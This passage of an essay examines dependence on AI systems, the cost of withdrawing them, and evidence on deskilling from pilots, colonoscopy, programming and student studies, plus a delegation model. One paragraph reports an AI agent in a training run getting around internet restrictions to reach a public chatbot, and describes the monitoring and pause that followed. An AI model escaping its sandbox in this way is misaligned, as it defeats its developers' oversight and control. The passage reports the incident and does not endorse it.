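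This figure covered only software releases, which about 2.4% of the users in question published on a given day, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change. The economists later replaced the study with a larger one that covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. That version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), found no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, and only small declines in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the two working days after the ban, and the quality of their work rose. This may be because they had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were less able to spot.

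The programmers could still use Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and the chatbots Claude and Bard, and some people evidently got around the block with software that hid their location. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people had forgotten how to work without it. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because coding agents have since taken over much more of the work and an effective ban on all of them would be a very different test.

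People can also lose access by accident. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted banking apps, messaging services and many other businesses for much of the day. According to Amazon, an automated system had left an important address record empty, and engineers had to correct it by hand. Businesses that kept a working copy of their service elsewhere could switch to it, while others had to wait. Much of the disruption fell on their customers, many of whom had probably not known they depended on Amazon.

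California's action against the driverless taxi company Waymo was deliberate and limited. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction zone, despite corrective measures after earlier incidents, and another had tried to pass police vehicles blocking traffic. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions. It must now show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways.

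Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that it had offered them in five of its 15 metropolitan areas and continued to serve ordinary streets in all of them. Riders could take a slower route or a car with a human driver, so they lost some time and Waymo lost some business. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over all its driverless miles. If that also holds on freeways, riders who switched to a human driver were less safe. The cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

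The regulator could act before anyone was hurt partly because little depended on the freeway service. If most Californians had given up driving and the state had no other taxis, officials might have had to wait for a much worse incident.

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in question. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on continued as normal during the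 pause.

The direct losses therefore fell mostly on OpenAI, which lost time and discarded a training run, while its customers still had the existing models. The pause is good evidence that a company can stop developing a system for eleven days, but it gives little evidence about dependence on systems already in use, because OpenAI left those running. Making development safer also has a lasting cost, since the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after its summer pause adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Next Web reports that the company does not plan to bill customers for it.

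| What people lost access to | Main substitute | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | Other AI tools, ways around the block, programmers' own skill | Experienced programmers, slightly, in routine work |
| Amazon's cloud services, October 2025 | Copies elsewhere, for businesses that had them | Businesses and their customers |
| Waymo's freeway rides, from November 2026 | Street routes and human drivers | Waymo and its riders |
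| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Models already in service | Mostly OpenAI |

The deliberate withdrawals in this table are a biased sample, because people are most likely to withdraw systems they can do without. The table is therefore poor evidence that withdrawal usually causes little disruption. The cloud failure is a better guide to dependence in this respect, because nobody chose when it would happen or which services it would affect.

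### Asking people whether they are dependent

Asking people whether they feel dependent is easier than taking a system away from them, but the answers are weaker evidence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent, but this group did not score as dependent on existing AI dependence questionnaires.

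The questionnaires may be flawed, because many of them are based partly on addiction research and ask about absorption, loss of self-control and the like. A person could score low on these and still be unable to write a job application alone. But the participants' own view isn't a reliable measure either, because those who used chatbots more often tended to say they were more dependent (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match), and frequent use is not the same as dependence. Many participants also said they felt their abilities were wasting away, which is a good reason to test those abilities.

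Italy's ChatGPT ban shows that people's sense of dependence can differ greatly from the measured effect of losing the system. Kreitmeir and Raschky mention developers who complained online that ChatGPT had become essential to their daily routine, yet the ban had little measurable effect on experienced programmers. A doctor who has never had to work without the diagnostic system could make the opposite error and feel independent when they aren't.

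### Keeping withdrawal affordable

The most direct way to find out whether a hospital can manage without its AI is to try it. The hospital could turn the system off in one ward for a day, at a normal workload, and measure how many patients the staff treat, how many mistakes they make and how long they take to get the old procedure working. A written plan is not enough because it may fail in practice, which is also why hospitals periodically run their emergency generators. Drills should sometimes be unannounced, since a ward that brings in extra doctors to prepare learns little about how it would manage on an ordinary day.

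As with setting cases aside for practice, some patients may get a worse diagnosis during a drill. The hospital can reduce this risk by having doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the system's, then using both to treat the patient. This tests the doctors' skill at little risk to anyone. It doesn't test whether the hospital has enough doctors or whether the pharmacy can fill a handwritten prescription, so it can't replace drills entirely.

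A fallback has to match the reason for withdrawing the AI system. A second AI supplier is useful if the first goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but not if both systems make the same mistake or if a court forbids AI diagnosis. An older version of the software protects against a bad update. Only people who can do the work protect against all of these, and they need regular practice as well as a salary. A hospital doesn't need to keep enough of them to do all of the system's work. It could decide in advance which patients can't wait, keep enough staff for those, and arrange for other hospitals to take some of the rest, as long as those hospitals don't use the same system.

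The hospital can value a fallback partly as insurance. Suppose withdrawal would cost 100 units without a fallback and 20 with one, and there is a 5% chance each year that the hospital will have to withdraw. The fallback then saves an average of 4 units a year (0.05 × 80), so the hospital should be willing to spend at least that much on it. The fallback is worth more than this because it also helps in years without an emergency. If a fault did 50 units of harm and no smaller remedy were available, a sensible board would tolerate the fault without a fallback but switch the system off if it had one. The supplier knows this, so it has more reason to fix the fault or keep its prices down.

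A hospital that pays for spare radiologists will still look inefficient next to its rivals every year until it needs them, and its board may be tempted to cut them after a few quiet years. A regulator could require every hospital that uses such a system to keep a minimum number of practised staff and publish the results of its drills. Then no hospital would lose business to its rivals by keeping a fallback, and patients could find out which hospitals are able to switch their systems off.

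## Whether people lose the skills they delegate

A hospital that wants to be able to switch off its diagnostic system needs doctors who can still diagnose without it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Their worry doesn't mean they have lost those skills, and even poor results without AI can have causes other than skill loss.

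Suppose an AI system that reads scans fails, and three doctors then read scans badly for different reasons. The first is a veteran whose skill has faded after years of leaving the work to the system (deskilling). The second is a newcomer who never acquired the skill. The third still has the skill but isn't looking carefully, having grown used to the system catching anything they miss. The first needs retraining and the second needs training, but the third may only need a warning.

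One test that morning would not be enough to distinguish the three doctors. An earlier test would show that the newcomer never had the skill. A second test with a good reason to concentrate, such as a bonus for every correct reading, should restore the colleague's score but not the other two doctors' scores. A few weeks of practice would probably restore the veteran's skill faster than it would teach the newcomer. To show that the machine caused any of this, researchers would also need to compare these doctors with similar ones who never used it, preferably chosen at random. Most existing studies have only one or two of these features.

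### The operator who waits for emergencies

The classic account of the problem, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), considers industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks, which often include handling emergencies.

An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching an automated process may now control it like a beginner. If the output starts to swing after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own handling. They also need more skill than usual, because they take over only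 when something is already wrong.

If a computer deals with 99 of every 100 disturbances that an operator used to handle, the operator gets a hundredth as much practice as before, and the remaining disturbance is probably one of the hardest.

Bainbridge expected knowledge to fade as well. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching can't replace this experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

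Even a skilled person may fail when they have to take over suddenly. Manual operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds has no time to do this, however much they have practised. A doctor called to a patient whom the system has managed alone for a week would be in a similar position, so a bad decision would not show that the doctor had lost any skill.

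Bainbridge's paper is short and contains more argument than measurement. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to stay through the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much people value their skill. Running the process manually may also have given the operators useful practice.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots are a good test of this argument because they once learned to do by hand almost everything that cockpit automation now does. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

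The pilots' hand-flying was still good. Only two of the 16 said they practised with both the autopilot and the flight director turned off (the flight director shows the pilot how to steer). Yet when the pilots flew that way, they strayed off course once in 48 attempts during the arrival. They kept to their assigned speeds somewhat less well than the autopilot, but the difference could be due to chance.

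The pilots did much worse at the mental tasks of flying. Without the flight computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. Nearly all could still work the equipment, but many lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, three descended below the permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

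Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that normally alerts pilots to them. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but 12 still drifted off their altitude. When the airspeed readings became false, 15 followed them until the aircraft warned of a stall, and half of the pilots received at least four warnings. The pilots noticed the problem but often couldn't work out what it was.

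The experiment doesn't show that the pilots had got worse, because nobody had given them the same test years earlier. An older study described by Casner and colleagues partly fills this gap. In 1971, Mengelkoch and two other researchers trained people to fly on instruments, stopped all their flying for four months, and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills had survived, but their mental skills had deteriorated badly. These people had stopped flying completely, whereas the 747 pilots flew every week but left the mental work to a computer. Still, both groups showed the same pattern, so it seems likely that mental skills fade first.

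About every two minutes, the 747 pilots also reported what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills by following along as the computer navigates, and lose them by letting their minds drift. That could be right, but a pilot who was distracted that day would also make more errors, even without having lost any skill.

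Deskilling was clearer among a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, which did not involve AI, for more than a decade. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and his team reported in 2018 that when the accountants no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Scientific American quotes him as expecting that future programmers may lack the foundations of coding if they never get hands-on experience.

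### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works. Two studies tracked doctors' detection rates when the system was off.

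Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that they averaged 28 years of experience. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced (226 of 795), and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after (145 of 648). The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though its true size could be from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

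Okumura, Kudo and colleagues got a different result at one Japanese centre, where half of the examination rooms had AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), they analysed 4,712 patients over three years, half of them examined with AI. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand got better even when the AI was off, and the weaker ones stayed about the same.

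| | Polish study | Japanese study |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four centres, 19 very experienced doctors | One centre, novices left out |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 |
| Time covered | Three months before AI and three after | Three years |
| Main comparison | Before and after AI arrived | Trend over time, with and without AI |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline |

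Study design could explain much of the disagreement. The Polish study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter might have caused the decline. The first period was mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter, when the patients or the workload may have been different. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

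The known differences between the patients don't explain the fall, however. Men are more likely to have adenomas, and a larger share of the later group were men (45%, up from 38%), which should have raised the detection rate. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower once the AI was in use. If a difference between the patients caused the fall, it was one that nobody recorded.

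The Japanese study has the opposite weakness and could have missed a real loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. The two groups of patients are comparable, but the same doctors examined both, so the study doesn't show how those doctors would have done if they had never used AI. Good doctors might have improved even more without AI. A brief slump in the first few months could also disappear in a three-year trend.

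Both results might be correct. Doctors could become careless when a new system arrives and recover once they are used to working both with and without it. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, the Polish researchers suggested that the fall occurred because doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the AI. That describes a drop in effort, which is more plausible than losing 28 years' worth of skill in three months. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study which found that people's eyes travelled less over colonoscopy videos when AI was marking growths. That habit could carry over to days without AI. A missed adenoma does the patient the same harm whether the doctor lost skill or concentration.

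The doctors in both studies continued to work regularly without AI, which may be what protects a skill. Neither study shows what happens to doctors who use AI for every examination.

### An argument about which growths matter

In one of the letters that followed the Japanese results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East noted that doctors had found more of the dangerous growths when the AI was off. They suggested that the AI distracted doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. This would be a harm from using the AI, not a loss of skill, and it would not show up in a detection rate that counts every adenoma equally.

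Henry and East wrote that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high without AI. That rate appears to be a share of all the growths found, which exaggerates the gap because the AI turned up many extra small ones. The two groups had the same number of patients, so comparing the counts is fairer. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. If the AI made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The counts of high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind, were nearly the same, at 79 without AI and 72 with it.

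In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference to whether a doctor saw them. They thought it more likely that the patients had differed in some unrecorded way, which is reasonable. They also suggested that doctors did well without AI because they had learned from using it. That is a less convincing explanation of the gap, because the same doctors worked in both kinds of room and would have taken any new skill with them.

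Doctors can in principle still learn from the AI, since a system that points at a growth also shows them what to look for. The reply cites a study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), which reported that trainees who started out with computer-aided detection had better results in later colonoscopies. Sánchez seems right, for now, to class the evidence of lost skill in medicine as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or a weak design and needs testing.

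### Learning something new with AI

Experiments can establish causes better than hospital records because researchers decide at random who gets the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

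The AI group scored 50% on average, and the group without AI scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had typically run into three errors of their own, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out what caused them. The AI group wasn't reliably faster either, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, in one case 11 minutes of a 35-minute session.

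Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
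| Asked a little at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| No AI | 26 | 67% | 23 min |

People who asked for explanations learned about as much as those without AI, and people who delegated the work learned much less. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Curious or able programmers may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes, so advice to ask for explanations might help other people less than the table suggests.

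These programmers had no knowledge of Trio to lose, so the experiment is about failing to learn a skill. They were also told to finish as fast as they could, which is how many people work under a deadline but not how they would try to learn. The assistant was an older one that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need much less input from a person, to have a larger effect. In an early trial run, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, which suggests that it may become hard to find people for the comparison group.

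### Giving up when the help disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 adults. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved fewer of these than people who had never had it (57% against 74%) and skipped more (20% against 11%).

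Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this test without knowing any arithmetic. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the chatbot group, so more weak participants stayed in the chatbot group. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the chatbot group scoring 71% and the comparison group 77%, and the difference in skipping could now be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap, 76% against 89%.

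The effect therefore seems real, but for arithmetic the second experiment's figures are a better guide to its size than the more striking ones from the first. The effect was concentrated among the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as those without a chatbot. These groups started with similar scores, which makes the comparison stronger than the one between programmers. But people again chose how to use the chatbot, and those who wanted quick answers may also have been less willing to make an effort later.

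A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions, so the gap between the groups probably has another cause. The comparison group may have done better because they had just practised on the earlier problems and the chatbot users hadn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have been getting instant answers also find ordinary work unusually slow and give up sooner. Participants received the same payment however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by giving up. Repeating the experiment with a reward for correct answers would help separate the two explanations. If the gap closed, it would mean that the chatbot users could do the problems all along.

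The experiments so far can show that delegating to AI causes a loss of skill, but they provide little evidence about whether the loss lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, and Shen and Tamkin within about an hour. A programmer who needs Trio at work every day might catch up within a week, or small losses could add up over years of use, and a short trial would miss either outcome. Studies of pilots and accountants cover long periods but can't easily show that automation was the cause.

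Research on students comes a little closer to answering the question. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students rather than just give answers reduced this harm but did not remove it. The researchers decided who got which version, so the result isn't due to better students choosing to use AI differently. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who did coursework with AI had lasting losses in performance. To find out whether the hospital's doctors lose skills by using AI, researchers would need to follow similar doctors for several years, some with AI and some without, and test them all unaided every few months.

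### When losing a skill matters

People often lose skills without much harm. Most adults can no longer do long division quickly, but this rarely matters because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong, and anyone who doubts one can try another. People can safely forget the procedure as long as they keep a rough sense of how large the answer should be, so that they notice when a slipped decimal point turns a dose of 5 milligrams into 50.

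A radiologist's skill at reading scans is harder to give up. If the hospital's system misses a tumour, no other cheap device will reveal the mistake, so somebody has to be able to spot it on the scan. Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction for programming. Remembering the exact wording of commands will probably matter less as AI writes more code, but people who supervise it have to be able to read code and find errors. The AI users in their study did worst at finding errors.

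A job can therefore include both skills worth keeping and skills that people can let go. Pilots may never again need to tune a radio beacon, but they still need to know where they are. To save training time, an airline could stop teaching beacon tuning and keep the exercise in working out a position, using whatever instruments the aircraft has.

Some skills matter because people build others on them. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, even if no adult ever needs to add two fractions by hand. A trainee doctor may learn what disease looks like by reading hundreds of ordinary scans. A hospital that delegates those scans to AI might think it is handing over only routine work, then discover ten years later that it has no experts for the difficult cases. Never acquiring a skill may therefore be more serious than losing one, because there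 may be no old ability to revive and eventually nobody left to teach it.

The number of people who keep a skill also matters. Most drivers can do without knowing how to repair an engine if there are enough mechanics. Similarly, a hospital could let most of its doctors lose the ability to read scans if a few specialists kept it and had time to check the AI system's work, and if the other doctors knew when to call them.

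People may still need good judgment as machines improve. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that when nobody can see how a system reaches its results, responsible use depends on the character and practical judgment of its users. It also argues that such judgment can't be reduced to rules and that machines therefore can't supply it. That is a strong claim, because modern AI systems learn much that nobody wrote down as rules. But even if machines could supply good judgment, people would still need some of their own to decide whether to trust a particular machine.

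### Moral deskilling

Moral judgment may be a skill that people can lose. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) calls this moral deskilling and develops the idea from Aristotle's account of virtue, which holds that people become honest by practising honesty.

1. Good intentions aren't enough for acting well. People also need moral skill, such as knowing when and how to tell someone a painful truth.
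2. They acquire this skill by repeated practice in real situations, at first with guidance from someone who already has it.
3. Automated systems can take over the situations in which they would have practised.
4. So people may lose their moral skill or never develop it, including the people whose job is to supervise the machines.

Vallor's main example is war. Soldiers learn restraint and compassion partly by having to decide whether to use force, and automated weapons could take those decisions away. Vallor thinks the risk remains even when a person watches the weapon and can stop it. This is Bainbridge's irony applied to ethics, because the person who must intervene has had no practice making such choices. Vallor also thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, as many people think craftsmanship is, so losing it would be regrettable even if machines always acted well.

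In the hospital, the equivalent might be deciding whether to stop treating a dying patient. A senior doctor learns to do this by sitting with many families, sometimes making the wrong decision and living with it. A younger doctor who has always had an AI recommendation might be able to explain the decision without having learned to make it.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects to the second step as Vallor applies it. If only war can teach people to judge rightly in war, then civilians cannot judge what their armies do, which would undermine democratic control of the military. Hovd thinks soldiers bring most of their moral skill from ordinary life. His example is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Vallor had cited Thompson as a model of military virtue, but Hovd points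 to Thompson's upbringing, church and time as a boy scout. Hovd expects the greater danger to come from technology that changes what military institutions can do.

Hovd is probably right that moral skill carries over to some extent, though Thompson's case can't show how much, since he had both a good upbringing and military experience. The objection also depends on people still getting moral practice in ordinary life. That is less certain if they delegate everyday moral decisions too, as some of Claude's users did when they asked it who was right in a quarrel and sent the messages it wrote. A soldier who grew up doing this would bring less skill to the army.

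There is very little evidence either way. Vallor accepts that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question that depends on how people use it, and recalls that in the 1920s people feared the telephone would ruin their capacity for moral interaction. *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, proposes testing the idea with philosophical analysis and psychology experiments because the technology is moving too fast to wait for long-term studies. Moral deskilling will be hard to measure in any case. Doctors can count the adenomas a colleague missed, but people disagree about the right answers to moral questions, so they will also disagree about who has become worse at finding them.

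### Practice without the machine

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The obvious remedy is regular practice without the machine. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

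The pilots' results support that advice. Seven of the 16 said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instruments, but they handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covered only a few familiar failures. They also doubt that hand-flying while following the flight director's commands maintains a pilot's instrument skills, since the computer still determines what to do. A doctor who types up a diagnosis the system suggested likewise gets little practice at diagnosing. If the hospital wants its doctors to stay able to diagnose, they have to practise working out diagnoses themselves, on varied cases.

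For learners, the alternative to banning AI is to make it act more like a teacher. Some chatbots already have a study mode, and the experiment with high school students suggests that guidance helps somewhat. But a student with a deadline can usually switch to a tool that simply answers. For this reason, Liu and colleagues regard such features as "band-aids" and want developers to build AI systems that support people's long-term abilities as well as meet their immediate requests. A school or hospital has more control than an individual student because it can decide which system its trainees use and when they may see the answer.

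There is not yet strong evidence for any of these remedies, so the hospital should also measure whether its doctors are keeping their skills. Zhou describes a programme at Stanford that tracks each doctor's detection rate and how long they spend on the inspection, and works with those whose detection rates are too low. A hospital that uses AI could do the same for examinations done without it. If a doctor's results fell, the hospital could try asking them to slow down before concluding they needed retraining.

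All of this takes staff time, and the need for it grows as the machine improves. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. Doctors get practice by correcting an unreliable system, but once the system is nearly always right, the hospital has to pay for that practice separately.

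## How delegation and loss of skill can reinforce each other

Experiments on lost skill usually fix how much help people can get from a machine. At work, people often decide this themselves, and their skill affects the decision. A doctor who notices that a diagnostic system is right more often than they are will probably pass it more cases. They then practise less and do worse on the cases they keep, which makes the system look even better by comparison, so they pass it still more. Conversely, a doctor who outperforms the system may keep most cases, improve with practice and have less and less reason to delegate.

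Two doctors who start out nearly equal could therefore end up far apart. Whether they do depends on how fast skill fades, how quickly people change their habits and how good the machine is. How these factors combine is hard to work out in words, so several researchers have built mathematical models.

### A model of skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, imagine a person who faces many similar tasks and gets a grade on each one. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, and p is the share of tasks they delegate. The machine has a fixed skill θa on the same scale. The constant Δ is the strength of the person's forgetting relative to their learning, and κ is how quickly they change p. The average loss at skill θ is (1 − θ)², so it is 0.36 for a doctor with skill 0.4 and 0.25 for a machine with skill 0.5.

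In their simplified form, the equations are:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)²]

The square bracket in the skill equation represents the balance between learning and forgetting. People learn more when they do more of the work themselves and have more left to learn, and they forget more when they delegate more and have more skill to lose. The bracket in the delegation equation compares the person's loss with the machine's. When the machine does better, the bracket is positive and p rises. The factors outside the brackets keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

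If a hospital rule holds p at 0.3 under the paper's default values (θa = 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3), learning equals forgetting when 0.7(1 − θ) = 0.6θ. Skill therefore stops changing at θ = 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Every doctor who starts with any skill ends up at this level.

If the doctor can adjust p, there are two stable outcomes instead. One is full skill with no delegation, and the other is no skill with full delegation. Between them is a tipping point (a saddle point, in mathematical terms) at θ = 0.5 and p = 1/3. There the doctor is as good as the machine, so they have no reason to change p, and learning balances forgetting. This balance is unstable, and almost any small push sends the doctor towards one outcome or the other. Doctors who start above a curve through this point, delegating more, end with no skill, and those who start below it end with full skill.

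Consider a doctor who starts with θ = 0.4 and p = 0.3. Learning (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) outweighs forgetting (2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24), so skill rises. The machine's loss is smaller than the doctor's, so delegation rises too. For a while the doctor is improving and also getting more help. But delegation grows faster than skill, and by the time p reaches about 0.4, forgetting has caught up. Skill peaks at about 0.43, still short of the machine's 0.5, and then falls for good. Solving the equations numerically gives this path, with time in arbitrary units:

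| Time | Skill with AI | Share delegated | Average loss with AI | Skill without AI | Average loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| In the long run | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The AI helps at the start, when the average loss is 0.33 with it and 0.36 without it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that in their model, anyone who starts out worse than the machine eventually reaches a point after which they would have done better without it. But the loss with AI hardly changes between times 2 and 6, while skill falls by a third, so a head of department who looked only at results would see nothing wrong.

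Small differences at the start greatly affect the outcome. If the doctor had kept p at 0.3, their skill would have risen to 0.54 and overtaken the machine's. If they had started at p = 0.2 and then adjusted freely, their skill would also have overtaken the machine's, and they would have ended with full skill.

### Why a better machine can leave more people unskilled

The tipping point is p = (1 − θa)/(1 − θa + Δθa), where p is the share of work delegated and θa is the machine's skill. With Δ = 2, raising θa from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the tipping point from 0.33 to about 0.11, because people keep increasing their delegation as long as they are less skilled than the machine. A doctor who delegates 30% of cases can reach a skill of 0.54, which is enough to beat the weaker machine but not the stronger one. To reach 0.8, the doctor would have to handle about 89% of cases themselves, although the stronger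 machine also gives them more reason to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising θa never shrinks the region that ends in low skill.

The problem also stays hidden for longer when the machine is better. The last column of the next table shows how long the same doctor, starting at a skill of 0.4 and practising without AI, would take to match each machine.

| Machine's skill | Tipping point (share delegated) | Average loss after full delegation | Time to match the machine by practising |
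|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 103 |

As the machine nears perfection, almost everyone who starts to delegate ends up with no skill, but the loss in output nearly disappears. If each unit of time in the model were a year, nobody could catch up with the best machine within a career, and patients would be better off with the machine throughout. People would still lose the ability to check the machine or work without it, which the model leaves out because it counts only graded output. How bad the low-skill outcome is for the hospital therefore depends on how likely the hospital is to need that ability.

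### Assumptions that decide the outcome

The hopeful outcome depends on the model's assumption that anyone who keeps practising eventually reaches perfect skill, and so can always overtake the machine. That may no longer hold for difficult diagnoses, since more practice probably wouldn't close the gap between the generalist doctors and the AI in Microsoft's study. If human skill had a ceiling below θa, the machine would always do better, and delegation would rise towards 1 from every starting point. Only the low-skill outcome would then be possible, unless somebody limited delegation.

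Other assumptions are too pessimistic. Skill in the simplified model decays towards zero, but a veteran radiologist is unlikely to forget everything. In the general version, skill can decay towards some higher level. If that level is 0.2, people who delegate everything keep a skill of 0.2, and the tipping point with the weaker machine rises from 0.33 to 0.45.

People may also learn from the machine's answers, as the Japanese colonoscopy doctors seem to have done. Huang and Vishnoi model this by adding a term of strength β that pulls a person's skill towards the machine's. A person who delegates everything then ends up with a skill of βθa/(β + Δ). When β and Δ are both 2, that is 0.25 with the weaker machine and 0.4 with the stronger one, so a better machine leaves people with more skill when this term is included. The term does not move the tipping point. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*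 (2026) also finds that more AI assistance lowers skill in the long run and can even reduce productivity, but its model treats AI help and human effort as perfect substitutes, so more help automatically means less effort.

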